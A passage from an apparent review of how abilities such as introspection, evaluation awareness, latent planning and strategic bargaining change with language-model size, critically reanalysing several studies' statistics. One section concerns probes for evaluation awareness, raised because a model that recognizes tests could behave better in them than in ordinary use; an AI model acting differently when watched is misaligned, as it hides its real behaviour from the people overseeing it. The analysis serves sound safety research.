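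Hahami and colleagues avoided the bias by injecting a concept into one of several numbered sentences and asking the model which one. With five sentences, guessing is right 20% of the time. At the best layer and injection strength, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than guessing, the 3-billion one reached about 65% and the 8-billion one about 88%. The Gemma 4 models also improved with size on a related task, scoring about 85%, 90% and 95%. The largest Gemma model has 26 billion parameters but uses only 4 billion for each token, about as many as the middle one. If Google trained both on the same amount of text, they took about the same compute to train, and the 5-point difference between them came from something other than training compute.

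They then trained the Llama models on the sentence task, using ten sentences, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy. The table shows accuracy averaged over all layers and strengths.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

After training on the task, the larger models' small advantage became a large disadvantage. One possible reason is that larger models have larger activations, so an injection of fixed strength disturbs them less. Hahami and colleagues also say that the skill carried over to judging which of two injections was stronger, because the 1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 30% to 52%. Guessing gives 50%, so the average shows no ability, although the trained model was always right at its best settings.

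Results from larger models depend heavily on the prompt. According to *Latent Introspection* (2026), adding a document about introspection improved Qwen models' detection of injected concepts but cut a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 75% to 38%.

### How a probe measures evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness matters for safety because a model that recognizes a test could behave better in it than in ordinary use. The disputed studies look for it inside the model with a probe, which here is a direction in the space of activations. Both follow a method that Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2025 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

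1. Take 203 written contrasts, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" with the options yes and no. Each contrast has one version whose answer fits a test and one whose answer fits ordinary use.
2. At every layer, average the activations for the test versions and for the ordinary versions. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This is the probe, v.
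3. Run the model on 400 other prompts, half from tests and half from ordinary use, taken from the Situational Awareness Dataset. At each token, multiply the activations by v, number by number, and add up the products. The average over all tokens is the prompt's score.
4. Compare each of the 200 test prompts with each of the 200 ordinary ones, which makes 40,000 pairs. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the scores are in the expected order.
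5. Repeat for every layer and report the best one.

The procedure measures whether a direction found in one small set of sentences also separates the sentences in another set. It doesn't rely on the model's stated opinions, and the model may or may not use the information that the direction captures.

### A power law with one family left out

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, report that evaluation awareness grows as a power of model size. Their measure is the distance of the best AUROC from 0.5, so the claim is

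|AUROC − 0.5| = a × N^b

where N is the number of parameters and a and b are constants. They describe the evidence as 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

The paper names only ten models from those families: five sizes of Gemma 3, two of Microsoft's Phi-3, two of Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The 15 may include Qwen 2.5 models that Chaudhary and colleagues left out of the main analysis. The paper gives no value for b and no table of scores, so readers can't use it to check the fit. Only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes, so most of the evidence for a trend within families comes from Gemma. With so few sizes, a line fitted to all the models mainly reflects the difference between small Gemma models and a large Llama model.

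A power law also cannot continue far, because the distance has a maximum of 0.5. Suppose the distance is 0.25 at 8 billion parameters and 0.35 at 70 billion. Then b is about 0.155, and the law predicts perfect separation at 700 billion parameters and impossible scores beyond that. A probe that separates two sets of prompts does not measure deception at any model size, although Chaudhary and colleagues say their law makes it possible to forecast "deceptive behavior" in larger models.

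Excluding Qwen affects the result more than any of this. Chaudhary and colleagues left the family out because its results looked anomalous and earlier studies had reported benchmark contamination. Their appendix shows that Qwen's scores did not increase with size. Leaving out a family partly because it does not fit the trend makes the trend look more regular than it is across models in general. Qwen 2.5 also comes in more sizes than any family they kept. With Qwen included, the finding would have been that scores rose with size in some families but not in another.

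Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested whether contamination was a good reason. He points out that the earlier evidence concerned mathematics benchmarks. He gave models the first 60% of 50 questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset and measured how closely their continuations matched the real endings. On a scale from 0 to 1, every model scored between 0.11 and 0.16, and Qwen did not stand out. Every model also predicted the test prompts less well than similar prompts from another part of the dataset, whereas memorized prompts should be easier to predict.

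That second check is less reassuring than Manek suggests, because the test prompts might be harder text. Comparing the model families is more useful. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model it was 1.9 times as high on the test prompts as on the others. For the Qwen model of the same size it was 1.5 times as high, and the two smaller Qwen and Llama models differ in the same direction. Qwen may therefore be slightly more familiar with the test prompts. That would hardly justify dropping the Qwen family, and it would not explain the pattern Manek found in it.

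### Eleven models and their sampling error

Manek tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. In Qwen, the best AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion. It was 0.754 at 14 billion and 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. A straight line fitted to the six Qwen scores falls by 0.01 per tenfold increase in size, and one fitted to the three Gemma scores falls by 0.15.

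Some of this variation comes from the choice of prompts. With 200 prompts of each kind, a standard approximation for the error of an AUROC of A is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + 199 × (Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] / 40,000

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). For A = 0.73 this gives a standard error of 0.025, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.05 in each direction. The difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.035, or less if both find the same prompts difficult.

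The drop of 0.170 in Gemma 2 is more than four standard errors, too large to attribute to the choice of prompts. The drop of 0.102 between the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models is about three standard errors, which is borderline. Because it is the largest gap among 15 possible pairs, it has to reach about 2.9 standard errors to count as significant, more than a pair chosen in advance would need. The partial recovery from 0.690 to 0.730 could easily be chance. The Qwen scores show no clear rise over a 64-fold range in size.

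Both studies chose the best layer after seeing the results, which biases their scores upward. If the probes carried no information, the AUROC at each layer would scatter around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.029, and the best of 30 independent layers would reach about 0.56 on average. Gemma 2's score at 27 billion parameters, 0.586, is only slightly higher. The true bias is smaller because neighboring layers are similar. A larger problem may be that test prompts and ordinary prompts differ in topic and style, so even a random direction would separate them to some extent. Neither study reports how well random directions do.

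The two studies also treat reversed scores differently. Suppose the probe's AUROC in one model is 0.30 at one layer and 0.65 at another. At the first layer, the scores separate the prompts fairly well but in the opposite order. Chaudhary and colleagues would record the first layer's distance from 0.5, which is 0.20. Manek uses the highest AUROC, so he would record 0.65, which is only 0.15 from 0.5. Part of the decline in Gemma 2 could come from layers whose scores became reversed, but Manek's table wouldn't show this because it gives only the peaks.

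His paper is a workshop contribution by a single researcher. Qwen is the only model family it shares with the earlier study, so it does not show that Chaudhary and colleagues measured their own models wrongly. On Qwen, the two studies agree that awareness does not rise with size, and both found that the second layer of the 32-billion-parameter model was the best.

### A check on more families

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of probe on 35 models and model settings, using part of the same dataset. The table compares its best AUROCs with Manek's.

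| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Best AUROC, in order of size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 | Manek |
| Qwen2, instruction-tuned | 0.5, 1.5, 7 | 0.71, 0.66, 0.68 | Nayan and colleagues |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 | 0.72, 0.75, 0.75, 0.73, 0.68 | Nayan and colleagues |
| Qwen3, reasoning on | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 | 0.73, 0.70, 0.73, 0.78, 0.70 | Nayan and colleagues |
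| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 | Manek |
| Gemma 2, instruction-tuned | 2, 9 | 0.69, 0.71 | Nayan and colleagues |
| Gemma 3, base | 1, 4, 12 | 0.76, 0.77, 0.70 | Nayan and colleagues |
| Gemma 3, instruction-tuned | 1, 4, 12 | 0.68, 0.76, 0.81 | Nayan and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.87, 0.69 | Manek |
| Llama 3.2 and 3.1, instruction-tuned | 1, 3, 8 | 0.86, 0.70, 0.72 | Nayan and colleagues |

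Scores rise clearly across the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, which make up half of the ten models that Chaudhary and colleagues name. They probably measured something real in this family. Scores don't rise across the base versions, so the trend depends on post-training. The Llama results closely match Manek's, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama model has the highest score in the table. If Chaudhary and colleagues had included it with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, their Llama trend would have looked quite different.

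The two Qwen3 rows use the same weights, with reasoning mode on in one and off in the other. Their scores differ by 0.05 at two model sizes. This gap is as large as many of the differences between sizes, even though switching the mode does not change training compute.

Manek's main claim is that the best layer for detecting the signal was usually near the end of the network in small Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models, and earlier in large ones. He cautiously suggests that large models represent the test context more abstractly. But an early peak could mean that the representation is less abstract, because by the second of 64 layers a network has done little to combine information across a text. A score averaged over tokens there may be close to a count of typical words. The finding also fails to replicate in Gemma 2. For the 9-billion-parameter model, Manek's best layer was almost the last, while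 Nayan and colleagues found layer 4 of 41 in both the base and the instruction-tuned version.

### Recognizing a test or recognizing its format

Benchmark questions typically have a set format, such as lettered options or tidy word problems, and a probe for test awareness may detect only this format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages, then rewrote the chat messages as benchmark questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests, but none of a set of conversational test items.

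A probe trained on all four combinations of format and purpose did much better. It misclassified only 7% of the rewritten messages and recognized all the conversational test items. This may not show that the model represents the purpose of a prompt, because the conversational test items all came from one dialogue dataset and the chat messages from another source, so the new probe could have learned to tell the sources apart. Devbunova used only one model, so we don't know how either result changes with model size.

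Nayan and colleagues applied their probes to Devbunova's prompts for ten Gemma models. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, whose scores had risen from 0.68 to 0.81 on the original prompts, now scored 0.75, 0.67 and 0.73 in order of size. The clearest upward trend in the table disappeared once a prompt's format no longer indicated its purpose. Larger Gemma 3 models may therefore have become better at representing the format of a test, with no measurable gain in representing whether a prompt is a test.

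How the probe is trained matters even more. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the direction from the 203 contrasts gave an AUROC of 0.71, while a logistic regression trained directly on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset gave 0.996 on new prompts. The model's activations thus contained nearly all the information needed to separate the prompts, though that information may have been about topic and style. The score of 0.71 reflects how well the 203 contrasts match the dataset more than how much information the model has, and differences between model sizes could also reflect that match.

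### Probes and stated answers disagree

Manek also showed the models the same 400 prompts and asked for a one-word answer, "evaluation" or "deployment". The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had the strongest probe score in its family, was right 47.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Llama 3.2 1B, which had the strongest probe score of all, gave a usable answer for 60% of the prompts, and 51% of those answers were right. Gemma 2 2B was the most accurate, at 77%, while Gemma 2 27B was right 51% of the time.

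Across the 11 models, the correlation between probe score and accuracy is −0.09. Among the six Qwen models it is −0.73, and in Gemma 2 both measures fall as size increases. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model would rank as one of the two most aware in its family by probe score, but as the least aware by its stated answers.

Some of the disagreement may come from comparing AUROC with accuracy. A model that gives "evaluation" a higher probability on every test prompt than on any ordinary one, but always answers "deployment", has an AUROC of 1 and an accuracy of 50%. Nayan and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating AUROC for the models' answers as well. They tested 37 models and settings, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 500 chat transcripts. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer were close to chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.71, compared with 0.82 for human judges on the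 same kind of transcript.

On this measure, scores rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17 at a fixed size, as much as the fitted trend predicts from making a model 5 to 270 times larger. The trend was fitted to all model families together, so its slope also reflects differences in their training recipes.

Size affected the two measures differently even when both were scored by AUROC. For Qwen3 models without reasoning, scores rose with size on the models' answers (0.67, 0.68 and 0.71 at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) but fell on the probe (0.75, 0.73 and 0.68). The two tests used different prompts, which may explain part of the contrast. Across all models, the correlation between probe and answers was −0.11 and not significant. Only one of 15 correlations among six awareness-related measures was significant. Models that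 were better at recognizing tests changed their behavior less when a harmful request was framed differently, for example as hypothetical.

The internal signal is still relevant. When Nayan and colleagues added a test-versus-ordinary direction to three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC of its answers fell from 0.68 to 0.55, while a random direction of the same kind left it at 0.69. Something along that direction therefore affects this model's answers. They did not repeat the experiment across model sizes within a family, so we don't know whether larger models use it more.

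Different behavioral tests can also give different thresholds for the same ability. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared responses under different framings and found that evaluation awareness appeared only in Qwen models with at least 30 billion parameters. Yet a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model tested by Nayan and colleagues could classify transcripts better than chance when asked directly. Models may be able to recognize a test at a much smaller size than the one at which this recognition changes their ordinary responses.

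Outsiders can measure awareness in frontier models only from the answers the models state. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, each followed by up to five yes-or-no questions, and scored each transcript by the share of answers that indicated a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the closed families, and AUROC rose by 0.13 from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. The companies do not publish the sizes of these models, which also differ in release date and post-training. Awareness can also rise during reinforcement learning while size stays the same.

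Part of any such gap can come from the test itself. Li and colleagues chose the best questions separately for each model because using a fixed set lowered AUROC by up to 0.08, slightly more than the gain Nayan and colleagues found for a tenfold increase in model size. Which model wrote the ordinary transcripts accounted for another 11% of the variation in scores, since every judge rated text by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. In a mixed set of transcripts, this effect was enough to change which model ranked as more aware.

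## Planning ahead and strategic play

Claims about planning need a causal test like the one Nayan and colleagues ran on evaluation awareness, because a model can hold information about a later word without using it.

Latent planning takes place in the activations. Models can also write out a plan before acting on it, but how well they do this depends heavily on post-training and on how much text they are allowed to produce. In strategic play, the best move also depends on what the opponent will do.

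### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by two conditions. The internal representation of a word must cause the model to produce that word at least two tokens later (forward planning) and to write text that leads up to it (backward planning). In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and this may cause it to write "Austin" later. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was called, so the sentence doesn't require backward planning.

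An experiment by Hanna and Ameisen shows why a probe is not enough to show planning. They asked models to continue a story by introducing an animal. A probe on Llama 3 8B's activations at the end of the prompt could often predict the animal. They then replaced the activations at that point with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the new animal appeared less than 10% of the time.

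Their main test, the choice between "a" and "an", uses 458 descriptions of professions and objects. The expected word needs "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105, so a model that always chose "a" would be right 77% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen therefore report recall separately for each article, which is the share of sentences needing that article where it was the model's top choice. All sizes of Qwen3 had more than 80% recall on "a". On "an", the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters had 0% recall, the 4- and 8-billion models were in between, and the 14-billion model passed 80%.

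Small models could usually produce the expected word when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, and models from 4 billion parameters up did so more than 80% of the time. In a second task, models had to give the number of animals left after some had gone. Models of all sizes could do the subtraction, but the small ones wrote things like "there are 1 dog" because they had not used the number in time to choose the verb.

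The size at which models succeed depends on the task. On the animal task, the 4-billion-parameter model chose "is" slightly less often than chance, while the 8-billion-parameter model always got it right. On a Spanish version of the article task, recall of the feminine "la" improved with size but never exceeded 60%, even at 32 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen3 is weaker in Spanish than in English and Chinese.

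### Changing the planned word

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find the plan inside the model. A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate one part of a model's layer, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature ideally stands for one concept, such as accountants. Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and was linked to the expected word, either because it raised the word's probability or because at least five of the ten texts that activated it most contained the word.

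They then set the planning features to zero on sentences the model had got right, and the probability of "an" fell. On sentences it had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. Neither change made much difference where the right article was "a", which a model can produce by default. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

The "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" mostly through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested the simpler explanation, that it does so directly, by repeating the interventions with all other features held fixed, and the effects became much weaker. Another objection is that a model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but this is less plausible for "is 1" in a sentence about dogs, where the interventions also worked.

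Multiplying the activations of the planning features also helped the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so these models have at least part of the mechanism. When they wrongly chose "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly chose "an". The two smallest models seldom had any active planning features, while the 14-billion-parameter model had many whether it was right or wrong.

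### Whether planning "emerges"

The paper's title says that latent planning "emerges with scale". Of the three claims in Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence, the absence of the ability in small models fits best, since the two smallest models never chose "an" and had almost no planning features. A sharp transition fits badly, because the middle sizes improve smoothly and have a partial mechanism. Nobody has tested whether results from the small models could have predicted the large model's success.

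Even the evidence that planning is absent is weaker than it looks, because recall is a pass/fail metric. The probability of "an" may have risen between the two smallest models without overtaking that of "a", and recall would not show this.

Compute also rises with model size in Qwen3. If Alibaba trained every size on the 36 trillion tokens that *ÜberWeb* lists for three of them, the 14-billion-parameter model took 23 times as much compute as the smallest. But each size had only one training run, and Alibaba distilled the small models from larger ones. "Develops gradually with size in Qwen3" would describe the result better than "emerges".

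### Rhyming couplets

A model has to plan one word ahead to choose between "a" and "an", and it could plan a whole line ahead when writing a rhyming couplet. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it". The model represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, and that representation shaped the words leading up to the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behavior in Qwen3 using 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as rhymes. It mostly rhymed without planning ahead. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line ending cause the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it has to match.

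They then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for a new one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. To test backward planning, they removed the last word of each new line and checked whether the rest of the line suited the new rhyme better than the original line did. It did not, since the models, when steered toward the new rhyme, were equally likely to produce it after either line.

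The models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. In the larger models, a few circuits contained a feature for one specific word that became active before the phrase containing that word, such as "in the night". Boosting such features in ordinary stories sometimes produced the whole phrase, more often in larger models. The effect depended on the strength of the boost, and such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

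### The same rhyme test in three families

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran a similar test on 14 models from three families. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and compared them with probes at the first word of that line. The line-break probes' advantage grew with model size in all three families. The trend was clearest in Google's Gemma 3, where the advantage rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters and clearly positive in the largest model of each family.

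The second experiment tested whether the models use this information. Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". While the model processed the "fright" line, they replaced its activations at one position with those from the "fear" line. If the second line the model wrote then rhymed with "fear", the activations at that position must have influenced the rhyme. The table shows how often this happened when they replaced the activations at all layers at once.

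| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Rhyme changed, last word replaced | Rhyme changed, line break replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 1, 15, 42, 53, 63, 76% | 7, 2, 7, 2, 7, 1% |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 37, 78, 90, 85% | 1, 0, 0, 67% |
| Llama 3 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 59, 87, 79, 75% | 2, 0, 0, 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Its rhyme depended on the last word of the first line up to about layer 30, and on the line break after that. At the best single layer, replacing the activations at the line break changed the rhyme 63% of the time (95% confidence interval 48 to 78%). Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters, and the rhyme could also be decoded with a probe at its line break, but replacing the activations there had almost no effect on the rhyme. As in Qwen3, the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first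 line.

Model family also matters more than size in the other column. Replacing the last word changed the rhyme about as often in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model (59%) as in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model (53%). The Qwen model took about 30 times as much compute to train, based on the 6ND formula and the token counts in *ÜberWeb*. This estimate excludes the compute for the larger models that Meta used to build the small Llama.

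The interval for Gemma-3-27B comes from only five pairs of lines, with 20 completions each, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90%. Resampling so few pairs tends to give intervals that are too narrow. A t-interval would run from roughly 39 to 87%, which is still far from zero. Ma and Rui also repeated the test with steering vectors for ten rhyme sounds and much more data. Steering at the line break worked 85 to 95% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and had almost no effect in the two other large models.

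The difference between the models is therefore probably real, but its cause is unknown. Size alone isn't enough, as Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B show. Within Gemma 3, the effect rises from 0% at 12 billion parameters to 67% at 27 billion, so testing only that family could have suggested that planning appears at about 27 billion. Architecture, training text and post-training could all matter. Chance could too, since some training runs of Zhao and colleagues' small models learned a method and others of the same size did not.

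It is also unclear whether Gemma-3-27B plans in the stricter sense. The model stores the rhyme at the line break and uses it later, which satisfies Hanna and Ameisen's first condition. But Ma and Rui did not test whether it chooses the words in the middle of the line to suit the rhyme.

### Guessing games and public goods

Strategic games raise a different measurement problem, because the best move depends on the opponent. Few studies test several models of known size from one model family on the same games, and most of those cover only two to four sizes. Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*.

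In the first game, each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to guess at random, with an average of 50, should guess 33.3. A player who expects everyone to reason that far should guess 22.2. If all players continue this reasoning indefinitely, they arrive at 0. Economists treat the guess as a measure of how many steps ahead a player thinks. People's first guesses average about 37.

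At moderate sampling temperatures (a setting for how random a model's choices are), guesses fell steadily with model size, excluding the 3- and 32-billion-parameter models. Teo gives a p-value of 0.042 for this trend, which is 1/24, the probability that four models would fall in exactly that order by chance. The test covers only the four sizes that fit the pattern, so it is weak evidence of a trend across all six.

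The 3-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models were the two exceptions. The smaller model guessed about 0.9 when Teo stored its weights in a compressed 4-bit format, 44.5 in 8-bit and 39.2 in 16-bit. Changing the storage format moved the guess across most of the human range without changing the model's parameter count or training compute. The larger model guessed 44.44 every time. We can't tell from this score how many steps of reasoning it took. The guess is less than one step from an average of 50, but it is also two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have started from the highest possible average and taken two steps.

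A lower guess can also be worse play. Against people whose guesses average 37, the winning number is about 25, so a model that reasoned all the way to 0 would lose to one that stopped after two steps.

In the second game, four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot gives each player 0.4 tokens, so the group gains when players contribute, but each player earns most by keeping everything. Teo told the models the other players' average contribution and measured how much each model's own contribution rose with it. At a temperature of 0.7, each extra token in that average raised the contribution by 0.18 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.27 for the 7-billion model and 0.57 for the 32-billion model. Among people who match others' contributions, the increase is usually 0.5 to 0.7.

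The smallest and largest of these differ by more than three standard errors, while the 7-billion model can't be distinguished from the smallest. Larger models played more like people, but this doesn't mean they played better, since a player who only wants tokens should contribute nothing whatever the others do. The resemblance was also incomplete, because people contribute less as the rounds go by, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every size. The models' initial contributions depended mainly on instruction tuning, with no significant effect of size.

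### Bargaining

Bargaining has a more natural score, the value of the deal a model gets. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) had four Gemma 4 models act as sellers. The seller and a buyer had up to 12 rounds to agree on 7 to 10 terms, such as price, delivery and service plans. Neither knew how much the other cared about each term. Sellers scored between 0 and 1 for a deal, depending on its value to them, and −0.3 for no deal. Each Gemma model played the same 1,152 negotiations against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra.

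Tabacof and Joglekar then trained each size with reinforcement learning, first at the same learning rate for all sizes and then, in a separate, shorter run, at three times that rate.

| Gemma 4 seller | Score before training | Gain at the shared rate | Gain at the tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.423 | 0.001 | 0.037 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.023 | 0.089 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.063 | 0.076 |
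| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.078 | 0.080 |

Before training, scores rise with size, but about four-fifths of the rise comes between 4.5 and 12 billion parameters, where Google also switches to a different architecture. Within each pair of similar models, at least doubling the size added less than 0.02 to the score. Tabacof and Joglekar decline to fit a scaling law for this reason.

The shared learning rate was too low for the small models, which misleadingly made larger models seem to learn much more from practice. At triple that rate, the 4.5-billion-parameter model gains the most, and the other two larger models gain about as much as they did before. Each result comes from a single training run. Larger models also used more compute per step, so even the corrected comparison is not at equal compute.

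A seller may not need to predict the buyer to score well. After training at the tripled rate, the 31-billion-parameter seller named specific terms in its first message in 99.7% of negotiations, up from 26%. A firm opening offer may explain much of its success, but Tabacof and Joglekar note that they did not compare the model with a scripted seller that makes one offer and waits.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested Qwen3 models as buyers haggling over a price. Among models from the same Qwen3 update that had not been trained to negotiate, scores rose with size, from −0.11 at 4 billion parameters to 0.01 at 30 billion and 0.11 at 235 billion. The paper nevertheless concludes that more parameters do not necessarily bring better outcomes. The two larger models are mixtures of experts, which use only 3 billion and 22 billion of their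 parameters for each token. If Alibaba trained all three models on the same text, the 30-billion model took less compute to train than the 4-billion one and still scored higher.

The same results show how much post-training can matter. An earlier release of the 30-billion model, with its reasoning mode off, scored −0.22. The updated version scored 0.23 higher, a gain about as large as the difference between the 4- and 235-billion models.

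Trends on other measures of bargaining are mixed. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters and the larger Qwen3-Max, whose size Alibaba has not disclosed, in supply-chain negotiations. Larger models less often made deals that destroyed value. Models of every size reached a deal in almost all negotiations, and Qwen3-Max took more rounds to do so than the 32-billion model. In *AgreeMate* (2024), larger Llama models generally reached agreement more often, but pairings that included the 8-billion model reached it least often. Agreement is a poor measure of skill because a buyer who accepts the first price always gets a deal.

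### Matrix games and closed models

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*. They had 22 models play 13 games, with each model playing each game 30 times. Most were matrix games, such as the well-known prisoner's dilemma, in which a table lists what each player earns for every combination of choices. They used the models' choices to estimate a reasoning level for each model in each game. A level-0 player ignores the opponent, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and higher-level players respond to a mix of players at lower levels.

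OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 led in most games. The next table gives the average published level across games for some of the models.

| Models | Average reasoning level |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 405B | 0.91, 0.81 |
| Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 8B and 70B (12 games) | 0.98, 1.57 |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B | 0.87, 1.03, 1.40, 1.65 |
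| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90, 2.48 |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini (sizes undisclosed) | 1.38, 2.61, 3.07 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not determine performance. The Llama 3.1 results support this, since the smaller model averages slightly higher than the larger one, which has fifty times as many parameters. But among the distilled models, which all learned from the same teacher, the average rises with size, although only one of the 13 games shows a rise at every step from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. If two games of incomplete information are excluded, the 14-billion model averages higher than the 32-billion model.

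DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are the same size and share their pretraining, so the gap between them must come from post-training. This gap is twice as large as the one between the smallest and largest distilled Qwen models.

The estimated reasoning levels may be unreliable. IBM's Granite 3.1 mixture-of-experts model, with 3 billion parameters, averages 2.37, well above GPT-4o and close to DeepSeek-R1. It would be surprising if such a small model reasoned that far ahead. Jia and colleagues estimate both a reasoning level and a sensitivity to payoffs from 30 plays of a game. When the game has two options, those plays show little more than how often the model chose each one, so many combinations of level and sensitivity may fit about equally well.

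Models may also have memorized the textbook answers to famous games. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports that a base model retrieved memorized links between a game's name and the right action. Adding solved examples to the prompt reduced its success on games with two options per player from 34% to 10%. A larger model that has memorized more textbook answers could therefore score higher on the prisoner's dilemma without being better at strategic reasoning. Newly generated payoff tables avoid this problem, but the available comparisons of model sizes mostly use familiar games.

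Rankings that include closed models are even weaker evidence about the effect of size. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), for example, compares one model from each of four developers, so size, training text and post-training all differ. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), models' negotiating scores correlate with their scores on MMLU (0.93) and on a set of mathematics problems (0.87). Generally capable models evidently negotiate better, but MMLU scores depend on the training recipe as well as on compute.

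Closed models do not always lead, either. As sellers in Tabacof and Joglekar's negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 and GPT-5.6-Terra 0.504, slightly below the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model before training on the task, at 0.525. Neither closed model was specially trained for the task, and a short prompt may not bring out their best performance. After training at the tripled learning rate, the 12-billion Gemma model reached 0.601, and even the 4.5-billion model scored about the same as both closed models.

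## Gains from further training and longer reasoning at a fixed size

Reinforcement learning brought a 4.5-billion-parameter Gemma model level with two closed models at bargaining without changing its size. A sweep over model sizes would miss a gain like this. Models use compute in pretraining, in post-training and in generating each answer. A larger model uses more at all three stages, but a sweep mainly measures the effect of pretraining, which has usually taken nearly all of the training compute. Post-training and longer reasoning can change a score while the parameter count (N) and the number of pretraining tokens (D) stay fixed. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found instruction-tuned models somewhat more accurate than base models on belief stories, so even ordinary post-training has some effect.

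### Reinforcement learning on belief stories

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five Qwen2.5 chat models on 3,200 questions about where people think an object is. "Where does Anna think the key is?" is a first-order question, and "Where does Anna think Ben thinks the key is?" is second-order. These questions went up to third order, and the researchers tested the models on 600 fourth-order questions. For each training question, the model wrote 16 responses, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

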